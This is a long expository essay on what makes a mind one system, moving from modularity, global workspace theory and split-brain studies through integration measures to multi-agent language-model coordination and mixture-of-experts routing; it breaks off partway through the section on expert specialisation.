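Sperber admits that this sketch of a mechanism is vague, but it shows that a mind could respond to a wide range of information without a general reasoner at its centre. Sperber's modules would also be less independent than the faculties described by Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, whose ideas influenced Fodor. In Gall's theory, the faculty for music has its own memory and judgement, and it doesn't compete with the faculty for mathematics for attention. A mind like that would be closer to a collection of separate minds. But people find it hard to do two demanding tasks at once, even on unrelated subjects, and the multiple-demand network is a likely reason.

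The Müller-Lyer illusion is also weaker evidence of a divided mind than it may seem. The lines still look unequal after someone has measured them, but the person doesn't end up with two opposed beliefs. They can rely on the ruler when cutting a piece of string to match the second line. A cheater-detection module that kept someone convinced of a friend's guilt after they had accepted proof of innocence would be better evidence. People sometimes hold on to suspicions like this, but they can also give them up when they learn more.

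Fodor's account of central cognition doesn't by itself separate one mind from many either. He modelled it on science, where botany can bear on astronomy, but no scientist knows all of both. Scientists bring the two together by publishing and reading, so a community can also be isotropic. The difference may be how quickly and completely information moves between the parts. An astronomer might take years to hear of a useful result in botany, whereas remembering today's date immediately changes what you believe about the wet street.

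## How the brain joins its specialists, and what happens when the link is cut

When you remember today's date and change your mind about why the street is wet, the date has to get from the part of the brain that retrieved it to the parts that are explaining the water. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, is the best-known account of how this happens. Dennett (2001), in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, quotes Baars's description of the brain as a "distributed society of specialists" with a shared working memory whose contents go out to the whole system. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later proposed which neurons might distribute them.

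### From competition to broadcast

When you read a novel while toast burns in the kitchen, some networks in your brain process the print, some the pressure of the chair and some the smells. They work at the same time, mostly without your awareness, and exchange information only along fixed pathways. According to *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, working in parallel lets the brain handle a huge amount of input. But you can't both go to the kitchen and stay in the chair, so something has to select what you act on.

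Usually a specialist's activity stays local and soon fades. But if the smell becomes strong enough, it activates some of the workspace neurons, which have long connections across the brain, and these suppress the others, so the novel loses its place in the workspace. Dehaene calls this sudden takeover ignition, and *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* describes it as all-or-none, meaning that a content either fills the workspace or stays out. The workspace neurons then send signals back that strengthen the smell network, whose own signals help keep the workspace active. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* gives this loop as the reason a content can outlast the event that caused it.

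While the loop lasts, other specialists can use the smell. Memory recalls that you put bread in the toaster, the speech system produces a curse, and the motor system takes you to the kitchen. According to the theory, you are conscious of the smell during this time but not of the chair. The theory also suggests how a mind made of specialised modules could be as open as Fodor thought reasoning was, because any content might reach any specialist, though only a few contents can do so at a time.

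Dennett tries to avoid bringing back the homunculus, someone inside the brain watching the workspace, by comparing consciousness to fame. In his account, the smell becomes conscious by gaining influence over what the rest of the brain does next. The networks that detected it stay where they are, and it doesn't travel to a special place to be noticed. The AI researcher John McCarthy had a similar idea in 1959, when he discussed Pandemonium, an early program made of competing "demons". He suggested that conscious thought might be what the demons shout for one another to hear.

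Dennett tells a story about Jim, whose first novel is about to make him famous. A magazine has typeset its cover story on him and a television show has booked him. Then an earthquake destroys San Francisco and takes the world's attention for a month, and Jim stays unknown. Dennett thinks consciousness, like fame, consists of its effects, so it makes no sense to ask what broadcasting adds to a content besides influence. The philosopher Ned Block disagrees, because he thinks people could have experiences that never gain such influence. Workspace theory implies neither view, since it allows broadcast to be either the cause of consciousness or the same thing as consciousness.

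Literal fame requires admirers who are already conscious, so Dennett uses "clout" instead, which simple homunculi can supply. A country, like a brain, has specialists, competition for attention and information that spreads to nearly every part. But a country's people are conscious and would still have plans if every newspaper closed, whereas a brain network that detects smells has no plans of its own.

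### A test with rules agreed in advance

Supporters of a theory of consciousness have usually tested it on their own, and their choice of method has often influenced the result. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. They tested workspace theory and its rival, integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a network influences itself as a whole. Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on what each predicted and what would count as failure, and researchers committed to neither collected and analysed the data.

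The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull. Workspace theory gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, so its supporters predicted that activity there would reflect what a person saw. They also predicted a burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, because a blank screen is a new thing to be aware of.

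From electrodes at the front of the brain, the researchers could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time, compared with more than 95% at the back and 50% by guessing. At the front, they found no information about which face or object a person had seen, and almost none about which way a face was turned, except in the magnetic recordings, where the signal may have leaked from elsewhere. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. The rival theory also did badly, because its supporters had predicted lasting synchrony among visual areas and the synchrony was brief.

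Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

The missing second burst is hard to dismiss, because many of the same prefrontal sites responded when the pictures appeared. But it counts against one account of where the workspace is more than against the idea that brains broadcast. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters could place the hub elsewhere and keep that idea. The result with turned faces matters more for the unity of a mind. Participants could see which way each face was looking, yet this information seems to have barely reached the front of the brain.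 Perhaps a brain broadcasts only the gist. If so, even an ordinary mind shares less among its parts than "broadcast to all" suggests.

### Cutting the corpus callosum

The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres, connects the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons occasionally cut it as a last resort against severe epilepsy, which lets researchers study what happens when the hemispheres can no longer communicate directly. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes how Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing patients who had had this surgery at the California Institute of Technology in the 1960s.

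Their experiments relied on how the body is wired. Visual information from the left of the point you are looking at goes first to the right hemisphere, and information from the right goes first to the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere also mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left one controls speech. If an experimenter flashes a picture to one side too briefly for the eyes to move, only one hemisphere of a split-brain patient receives it directly. Blindfolding the patient and putting an object in one hand has the same effect.

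| Where the picture or object is | Hemisphere that receives it | What the patient says | Hand that can pick out a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right visual field or right hand | Left | Names it | Right |
| Left visual field or left hand | Right | Reports nothing or can't name it | Left |

*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a filmed demonstration in which experimenters flashed the word "Texas" on the left to a patient called Joe. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, but he couldn't explain why, which makes him look a lot like two people.

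Sometimes the halves seem to combine what they have received. Another patient, J.W., saw "arrow" on one side and "bow" on the other, and his left hand drew a bow and arrow. But when he saw "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never the food. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Unifying control over the body* that the two hemispheres had controlled the hand in turn, so the words were combined only in the drawing.

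Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients seem ordinary and say they feel unchanged, although nobody has observed their daily lives systematically. Even in laboratory tests, some information crosses between the hemispheres. De Haan and colleagues report that patients can detect a flash anywhere in view and point to it with either hand. They can also judge whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. Yet most patients can't tell whether a shape on the left matches one on the right.

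### Divided perception, united action

In 2017, Pinto, Neville and colleagues challenged the textbook account summarised in the table. In *Split brain*, they tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. As the textbook account predicts, neither could compare pictures across the two sides of the visual field. But wherever an object appeared, both could report its location, and did much better than chance at reporting its tilt or identity. Answering with the left hand, the right hand or speech made no difference, even on trials where they felt confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

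Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that the two halves might be helping each other, and they restated the case in the 2018 letter with Hillyard and Michael Miller. They mainly suggest cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere makes a small movement that the other can detect. If the eyes twitch to the left, for example, the left hemisphere can infer that something appeared there. An earlier experiment shows that cross-cueing can even convey a number. A patient, L.B., had to name a number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, where his speaking hemisphere couldn't see it. He was accurate but took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out".

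Cross-cueing can pass very little information in a given time. Three yes-or-no signals would be enough to identify one of the eight numbers from 2 to 9, and L.B. had to count to get even that across. An eye movement can easily signal a place, but not an object such as a spoon. Volz and colleagues think the data fit this, since on their reading the patient in one of the experiments could use the "wrong" hand to report where a picture was but not what it was. The two camps therefore disagree about the results as well as the interpretation.

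Volz and colleagues offer two other explanations. Each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, at least for simple pointing, and crude information may cross through deeper parts of the brain that surgeons leave intact. There is separate evidence for such routes. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* reports that some networks still span both hemispheres after a complete cut. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, which pools fifty years of data from individual patients, covers tests in which people press a button when they see a light. The halves can still coordinate after a complete cut, but when the light is on the opposite side from the hand, patients respond roughly 36 to 61 milliseconds later than when it is on the same side, a larger delay than in healthy people.

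Reaction times could help settle the dispute over cueing. Pinto's team found no significant delay when the patient pointed with the "wrong" hand, which counts against a slow exchange of cues. Volz and colleagues reply that the patients had had many years to get faster at cueing, and that the team didn't report reaction times for spoken answers, where a delay would be most revealing. They also cite tests in which split-brain patients searched for a target about twice as fast when the display was spread over both sides of the visual field, an advantage healthy people didn't show. This is good evidence for two independent systems of attention, but it doesn't settle whether each has its own consciousness.

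### A centimetre of fibres

One recent patient, B.T., lost nearly all of the connections in his corpus callosum but is not nearly as divided as patients who lost them all, which suggests that unity doesn't depend on the number of connections. His surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but had to stop because an artery in the area was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre at the back, in a part called the splenium.

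That part mostly connects visual areas, so researchers expected B.T. to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with each hand. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared him with three patients whose cuts were complete. In one task, the experimenter touched a finger and the blindfolded patient had to show the matching place on the other hand. B.T. got 10 out of 10. The others got 3 out of 8, 4 out of 30 and 0 out of 3, although all three did well when they could answer with the touched hand. B.T. also named objects in his left hand, counted fingers on either side and copied patterns with blocks equally well with both hands.

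T.J., a patient with a complete cut, had problems that B.T. had escaped. She said she felt nothing in her left hand, although she had located touches on it without a mistake. Her right hand couldn't arrange four cubes into a square, and she blamed her eyesight, but her left hand then quickly copied most of the patterns.

*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a companion study of the same group of patients by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, also reports that patients with partial cuts kept widespread coordination between the hemispheres, while complete cuts severely disrupted it. Miller, one of the researchers, told Fernandez that B.T.'s brain activity looked normal. The researchers suspect that his brain rerouted its signals through the remaining fibres during the six years after the operation.

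The numbers of trials are small, and B.T. had six years to adapt, while the other three had between six months and just under three years. Time alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since patients with complete cuts can still show the classic deficits many years later, but it may be necessary. Some earlier patients who kept only the splenium had partial deficits when researchers tested them within months of surgery. Bekir and colleagues also suggest there may be a threshold, so that slightly fewer fibres would have left B.T. divided.

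They treat their results as evidence against Pinto's claim of united action, because all three patients with complete cuts showed the classic pattern. This is fair for these patients, but none of them had the many years of practice that Volz and colleagues use to explain Pinto's results. B.T. matters more to the larger question than this dispute does, because a narrow link was enough for two hemispheres to perform as one on every test the researchers tried. The unity of a mind therefore doesn't seem to shrink in proportion to the bandwidth between its parts.

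### One mind, two, or no whole number

In *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* (1971), Thomas Nagel concluded that a split-brain patient has no whole number of minds, after rejecting five other answers. He argued that the right hemisphere performs too intelligently to be an unconscious automaton, and that its experiences fit together too well to be stray ones belonging to no mind. The patient's everyday behaviour is too well coordinated for two minds, and we can't imagine having one strangely divided mind. He also rejected the idea that a second mind exists only during experiments, because a flash on a screen could then create a mind. Nagel thought that "the idea of a single person, a single subject of experience and action" (quoted in *phenomenal disunities in the split brain*) was in trouble, and he suspected that it might not survive even for people with intact brains.

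Others still argue that the patient has a whole number of minds. The philosopher Tim Bayne holds that the patient has one unified experience but can't use all of it for every purpose, so Joe would see "Texas" without being able to say so. Healthy people provide some support for this view. When they follow moving objects on both sides of a screen, each hemisphere tracks its own side separately, but people seem to see a single scene. It is hard to find anything that would count against Bayne's view, though, because the surgery has divided the reports we would use to test it.

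Volz and colleagues count two streams of consciousness in split-brain patients, because the right hemisphere can match pictures to words and hold them in memory without the speaking hemisphere knowing. The strongest case may be patient P.S., who had unusually good language in both hemispheres. *A divided mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes P.S. as the first split-brain patient to clearly have two conscious processes. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argued in a 2018 book that a split-brain patient has two minds but is still one person.

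De Haan and colleagues, who include Schechter, Bayne and researchers from both sides of the dispute over Pinto's results, agree that the evidence doesn't yet settle whether split-brain patients have one consciousness or two. They take seriously the possibility of one and a half points of view, or of two minds that share some experiences but not others. In *Counting Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that the number of conscious subjects can be indeterminate, because the processes behind consciousness are complicated enough to leave borderline cases. Workspace theory seems to favour two subjects, because each hemisphere has its own prefrontal hub for broadcasting. Evidence that split-brain patients have one consciousness would therefore be a problem for the theory.

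De Haan and colleagues propose a test in which a split-brain patient chooses freely among four options and imagines the activity assigned to that choice, while a scanner reads the choice from each hemisphere. If the two hemispheres regularly chose differently, it would be hard to maintain that one mind was choosing.

The test would also help count agents in List's sense, which is a separate question from counting minds. When the left hand picks out a spoon that the patient denies having seen, the right hemisphere clearly has a representation that the speaking half lacks. It is less clear that the right hemisphere has its own goals, because both halves share a body and a past, and both seem willing to do what the experimenter asks. If the two halves did make different free choices, a split-brain patient would be a good candidate for a group agent with two members, since the patient as a whole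 still makes plans and keeps friends.

### Two brains with a bridge

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, are the reverse case. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind*, in The New York Times, describes brain images that show a thin line of tissue between their brains. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, calls it a thalamic bridge, after the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from the senses. No other case like it appears in the scientific literature.

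Most of the striking evidence comes from the twins' family. An article quoted in Mind Hacks' *best of both worlds* (2010) reports that one girl would look at a cup and the other, who couldn't have seen it with her own eyes, would reach for it. Sometimes, when nobody was speaking, Tatiana would say "Stop that!" and smack her sister. Their relatives took this to mean that the girls shared thoughts.

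These stories are weak evidence of shared thoughts. Twins whose heads are joined feel each other's movements, so Tatiana may have been objecting to a movement. The reach for the cup is harder to explain this way, but we have only a relative's memory of one success and don't know how often the girls missed. The obvious experiment is to reverse the split-brain test by showing one twin a picture that her sister can't see and asking the sister what it is.

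Even a correct answer wouldn't settle whether the twins share an experience. Information could pass across the bridge and produce a separate experience in each girl, much as two people can each see the same film. *A case of shared consciousness* (2020) accepts that practical experiments can't decide this directly, but argues that the twins most likely do share experiences because the brain processes each piece of content in a particular place. If that place serves both girls, they may share a single experience. The argument depends on an assumption about where experience happens, a question the *Nature* study left unsettled.

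Whatever crosses the bridge, it hasn't made the twins one agent, since one can be annoyed with the other. B.T., whose hemispheres are joined by a centimetre of fibres, behaves as one person. The number of fibres alone couldn't explain this difference, because B.T.'s link connects two halves that had worked together as the brain developed, whereas each twin has two hemispheres of her own.

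## Ways to measure how integrated a system is

Integration is the degree to which the parts of a system depend on one another and work from shared information. The number of fibres between two hemispheres or two brains is a poor guide to integration, so it may help to compare the connections between the parts with the connections inside them.

### Strong blocks and weak links

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI researcher, made this comparison for an imaginary building in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). No heat passes through the outside walls, a little passes through the walls between rooms, and a lot passes through the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the building has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, and each cubicle also shares a wall with one in the other room. The table gives the rate of heat flow between cubicles, in degrees per hour for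 each degree of temperature difference.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 0.5 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | – |

The large numbers form a block for each room, and the numbers outside the blocks are zero or small. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. If the cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees in room A and at 18 and 12 in room B, then after five hours both cubicles in A are at about 24.5 degrees and both in B at about 15.5. After eight days the whole building is within about a tenth of a degree of 20.

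Simon concludes that each block behaves almost as if the others didn't exist in the short run. In the long run, the blocks affect one another only through their overall states, so one temperature per room is enough to track how the rooms affect one another. Room B would have ended up at much the same temperature if the cubicles in A had started at 26 and 24 degrees, because their average would still have been 25.

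Whether two parts count as one system depends partly on how long we watch. The hemispheres of the split-brain patient L.B. were separate over a fraction of a second, but with time for silent counting they could arrive at the same number.

Where we draw the boundaries between a system's parts also depends on which links we treat as weak. In Simon's chemical example, the bonds inside a molecule take about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole to break, and the hydrogen bonds between molecules take about 10. If we ignore all bonds weaker than a cut-off just below 80, the substance divides into separate molecules, while a cut-off below 10 leaves many of the molecules joined.

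Simon thinks most natural and social systems are nearly decomposable, but he makes an exception for consumption in an economy, which has strong links to most other sectors. A global workspace would be a similar exception in a brain. Its row in the table would have large numbers in nearly every column, so the brain wouldn't divide neatly into blocks.

### Where one part ends and another begins

The philosopher John Haugeland applied this kind of analysis to the mind in *Mind embodied and embedded*. In the definitions quoted in Aizawa's *Haugeland on Systems*, a component is a fairly self-contained part that affects other components only through interfaces. An interface is a point of contact where the interactions are "well-defined, reliable, and relatively simple". If two things interact too richly to have an interface, they have no boundary between them and belong to one component.

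Adams and Maher's *Cognitive Spread* illustrates the idea with a university. A philosophy department may have offices all over campus, but its members choose a new colleague together in long meetings and then send the dean a short report. If there are four candidates, the report needs to carry only two bits of information, because two yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of them. The dean can act on the report without knowing how the argument went. If the dean instead came to every meeting and argued about every candidate, there would be no simple point of contact, and the dean would be part of the department for the purpose of hiring.

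By this standard, an intact corpus callosum joins the hemispheres into one component, while L.B.'s counting is a narrow interface between two components. AI agents that exchange text also have an interface, and sharing hidden states would widen it.

Haugeland used the criterion to argue that a mind can extend into the world. His example is driving from Berkeley to San Jose by getting on the right road, staying on it and getting off at the end. The road does the job that a map in memory would do. Haugeland thinks the driver interacts with the road so closely that the road is part of the system that finds the way.

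Miłkowski (2017), in *Situatedness and Embodiment of Computational Systems*, contrasts this with Simon's view that no organism ever deals with a real situation in its full complexity. A driver ignores most of the information available on the road but still needs a steady stream of it to steer. Two people could therefore accept Haugeland's criterion and disagree about how much information that stream carries.

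A wide channel isn't enough for a shared mind. Adams and Maher describe Nat, who goes bungee jumping. We can't explain how Nat's body or the cord moves without describing both, but the cord takes no part in Nat's thinking. They conclude that a coupled system thinks as a whole only if it represents things and takes responsibility, as a whole, for getting them right.

Aizawa objects that some systems have no suitable interfaces. For example, anatomists speak of the muscular system, although the muscles that turn the eye have no natural connection with those in the calf. Aizawa suggests that a common function and a common mechanism help to unite them. In the discussion below the post, Miłkowski answers that two mobile phones also share a function and a mechanism but don't form a system.

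### Working together on many tasks

Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, measures integration by how likely each mechanism is to help produce a behaviour when the others do, across many kinds of behaviour. The measure does not use the connections between mechanisms. It is based on Rupert's view that human intelligence is flexible because many mechanisms can work together in different combinations.

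Suppose a person uses three mechanisms: one that detects edges in what they see, one that works out the grammar of sentences, and a pocket calculator. They always use all three to split a restaurant bill with a friend, but only the first two to tell stories at dinner.

We first list every group of two or more mechanisms, which gives three pairs and one trio. We then split each group in two in every possible way, and find the probability that one side contributes to a behaviour given that the other side does. Each pair gives two probabilities and the trio gives six, so there are twelve for each kind of behaviour.

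| Probability | How many | Splitting a bill | Telling a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight given grammar, or grammar given sight | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The calculator, alone or with another mechanism, given the rest | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| The rest, given the calculator alone or with another mechanism | 5 | 1 | no cases |

Next we rank the probabilities and look for a gap between high and low values, which here falls between 1 and 0. Then we count how often each mechanism belongs to a group with a high probability. Splitting the bill gives each mechanism ten appearances. Telling stories gives sight and grammar two each and the calculator none. If the person does twenty kinds of things, like telling stories, that use sight and grammar but no calculator, the totals are 50 for sight, 50 for grammar and 10 for the calculator. The gap between 50 and 10 marks the edge of the person's cognitive system, which includes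 sight and grammar but not the calculator.

A phone that helped with enough different tasks could count as part of the integrated system. Four mechanisms already give 50 probabilities for a single kind of behaviour, and real cases would involve many more. Rupert expects clear gaps among the probabilities if integrated systems are a natural kind, but allows that there may be several gaps, so one person might contain cognitive systems nested inside one another.

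Rupert excludes oxygen from the system because it contributes to every process in the body and does nothing distinctive for intelligent behaviour. Light does do something distinctive, since vision depends on it, but he excludes it too because he counts only mechanisms that persist, and no particular bit of light contributes repeatedly.

In *Cognitive systems and the changing brain* (2017), Felipe De Brigard objected that the neural mechanisms behind a mental process change over time. As people age, for example, some tasks come to rely less on the back of the brain and more on the front. Rupert replies with the example of a mechanism that used to work with twelve others but has fallen out of use. Counting only pairs, its appearances drop from 24 to 12. Those 12 remain because the others were active every time it was. Rupert therefore amends the measure so that it depends on what a mechanism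 would contribute if the situation called for it, which excludes one that no longer works. Rupert (2021) builds a theory of the self on the same account.

The philosopher Andy Clark objected that the measure would split a mind made of modules into separate systems, since modules hardly interact. Rupert answers that the measure doesn't require interaction. Two people might often give to the same charity without having met. Similarly, sight and grammar might never exchange a signal and still both be at work in nearly every conversation, because people usually look at whoever they are talking to.

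Rupert's and Haugeland's criteria can give opposite answers. If sight and grammar are modules that never interact, Rupert's measure can put them in one system, while Haugeland's separates them. Simon's table would also separate them, because the entry for their interaction would be zero. Haugeland includes the road to San Jose in the driver's cognitive system, but the road helps with only one kind of behaviour, so it would score as low as the calculator on Rupert's measure.

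Rupert's answer seems better for modules, because a person who uses both sight and grammar to hold a conversation is one speaker, however the two are connected in the brain. But the measure starts from a subject whose behaviour we can list, so it is less useful when we don't know how many subjects there are, as with split-brain patients.

### Information in the whole and in the parts

Information measures don't require a subject, because researchers can calculate them from recordings of any system's behaviour. The basic quantity is mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

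Integrated information theory, the rival of workspace theory in the *Nature* experiment, measures the unity of a system with a quantity called Φ (phi). Rupert suggests that Φ might identify cognitive systems even if it has nothing to do with consciousness. The theory's own definition is elaborate, but a simplified version for two parts is

Φ = I(whole now; whole next) − I(part 1 now; part 1 next) − I(part 2 now; part 2 next)

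Suppose the parts are two lamps, each starting on or off at random. If each lamp always copies the other's last state, the current state of the pair fully determines its next state, which is 2 bits of information, while each lamp's current state gives no information about its own next state, so Φ is 2 bits. If each lamp instead stays as it is, the pair still gives 2 bits, but each lamp gives 1 bit about itself, so Φ is 0.

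Now suppose that the lamps always match and never change. The whole gives only 1 bit, because the lamps share a single state, but each lamp also gives 1 bit, so Φ is 1 − 2 = −1. A negative amount of integration makes little sense. The formula produces one here because it subtracts the same bit twice.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that "integration" runs together two different things. Parts may carry the same information, which is redundancy, or they may reveal something only in combination, which is synergy. Partial information decomposition separates these. For two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y,

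I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Each source's own information about Y is its unique part plus the redundant part. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so we need one more rule. A common one sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Here are three examples in which Y has two equally likely values:

| Example | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Result |
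|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two newspapers correctly report who won a match | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit redundant |
| One witness saw who won and the other didn't | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit unique |
| Two switches control the light on a staircase | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit synergistic |

Flipping either staircase switch always changes the light, so you can't tell anything about the light from one switch unless you know the position of the other. Synergy is fragile because you lose all the information if you can't see one of the switches. If two newspapers carry the same story, you can lose one and still have all the information.

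*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extension that divides up the information two parts' present states give about their next states, as Φ is meant to do. But researchers have proposed several rules for redundancy, some with incompatible aims, and a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources.

### Ten models guessing a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used the decomposition to test whether groups of language models are more than collections of individuals. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

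Suppose ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to 205. If every agent guesses 25, the total is 250, and if they all then guess 12, it is 120. Identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can reach 205 only if some agents guess higher than others.

Riedl gave 200 groups a plain prompt. In another 200 groups, each agent received a persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. In the final 200, each agent received a persona and an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess.

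One test compares the group with its members:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X₁₀,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

V is the group's error, and each X records whether one agent's guess was high or low relative to an equal share of the target. A positive S means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do when the information from each guess is added up. Riedl also measured the synergy within every pair of agents and how well every group of three predicted the next error. He repeated the calculations on shuffled data to see what chance would produce.

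After correction for bias, S was typically above zero with all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone would produce. Pairs gave stronger results, with significant synergy in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the added instruction.

Groups of three agents predicted the next error better than chance only when given the added instruction, and even then the third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair predicted. Agents with that instruction also settled into the most distinct roles. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn "mere aggregates" into collectives with a structure of their own.

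The evidence for synergy depends on the method. Riedl repeated the pair test with guesses sorted into three levels instead of two. When he removed simple trends over time, only the groups with the added instruction lacked significant synergy. When he instead subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that merely followed the feedback, only those groups showed significant synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the second comparison because it rules out patterns that need no coordination. That is reasonable, but the test needs repeating on other tasks because the result reverses with the choice of baseline.

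The three kinds of group also succeeded about equally often. Synergy and redundancy together predicted success (p = 0.014), but neither did by itself. This is consistent with the game, in which the agents have to aim for the same total while guessing different numbers.

The other measures would probably not count the ten agents as one system. Each agent produces its guess through an enormous calculation inside one model, and the group sends back a single bit per round. On Simon's account, the agents are ten strongly connected blocks with very weak links between them. On Haugeland's, they are ten components with a narrow interface. On Rupert's measure, all ten contribute to every total, but to only one kind of behaviour.

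Synergy also can't show whether a system is one agent or several. Riedl and Rosas report that it occurs inside single language models, between attention heads, the units that combine information from earlier tokens. It is strongest in the middle layers, and disabling the heads with the most synergy does the most damage on complex tasks. In human brains, synergy is concentrated in regions linked to higher cognition. But the staircase switches, which have no goals, also have a full bit of synergy.

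Riedl similarly warns that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thought. By List's conditions, the guessing group would need beliefs and a goal of its own to count as an agent. But each member's goal of reaching the number, together with the feedback and its expectations about the others, may be enough to explain every guess.

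## Mixture-of-experts models: specialists inside one network

The parts of a mixture-of-experts model work together far more closely than the ten agents in Riedl's guessing game, because they all read and change the same list of numbers inside one network.

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, each layer applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token's hidden state separately. The model adds the network's output to that hidden state. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

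Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a much-studied example. It has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and eight experts per layer process each token (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026, *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*). The model therefore uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token.

### One token at one layer

Suppose the hidden state h has just two numbers, 2 and 1, although real ones have thousands. The layer has four experts and uses two per token. For each expert, the router holds a row of numbers as long as h. It multiplies each number in the row by the matching number in h and adds the products to get a score s. Expert 1's row is 1 and 0.1, so its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.1.

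| Expert | Router's row | Score | Weight | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.4, −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.4, 2 |
| 3 | −1, 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 0, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | none |

The router keeps the two highest scores and turns them into weights g that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (the sum of exp(s) over the chosen experts)

Here exp(2.1) is about 8.17 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The other experts get a weight of zero and the computer never runs them, which is what makes the design cheap. The layer then adds the weighted outputs E to the hidden state:

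new h = h + g₁E₁(h) + g₂E₂(h) + … + gₙEₙ(h)

The first number becomes 2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 2.2, and the second becomes 1 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9. The next layer starts from these two numbers and has its own router and experts.

A dense layer is the special case with one expert, whose weight is always 1. Harsanyi also used a weighted sum, but his added up how much each member liked an outcome, while a mixture-of-experts layer adds up changes to a shared description of the text.

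The idea is older than language models. Robert Jacobs and co-authors proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and in 2017 Noam Shazeer and co-authors showed that a large network could work well while running only a small fraction of its experts. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, describe a persistent difficulty, which is that a router can come to send nearly everything to a few experts and leave the rest idle. Engineers can add random noise to the scores during training, so that other experts get a turn. They can also add a penalty:

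penalty = α × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

where f is the share of tokens an expert receives, P is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With two experts, an even split gives a sum of 0.5, and sending everything to one gives 1. The penalty spreads the work but doesn't determine what kind of work each expert gets.

### Narrow tasks and a standing committee

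Since nobody assigns roles to the experts, researchers have to find out afterwards what each one does. Some have reported experts that specialize in broad subjects such as code, while others have found that routing mostly follows surface features, such as which word a token is.

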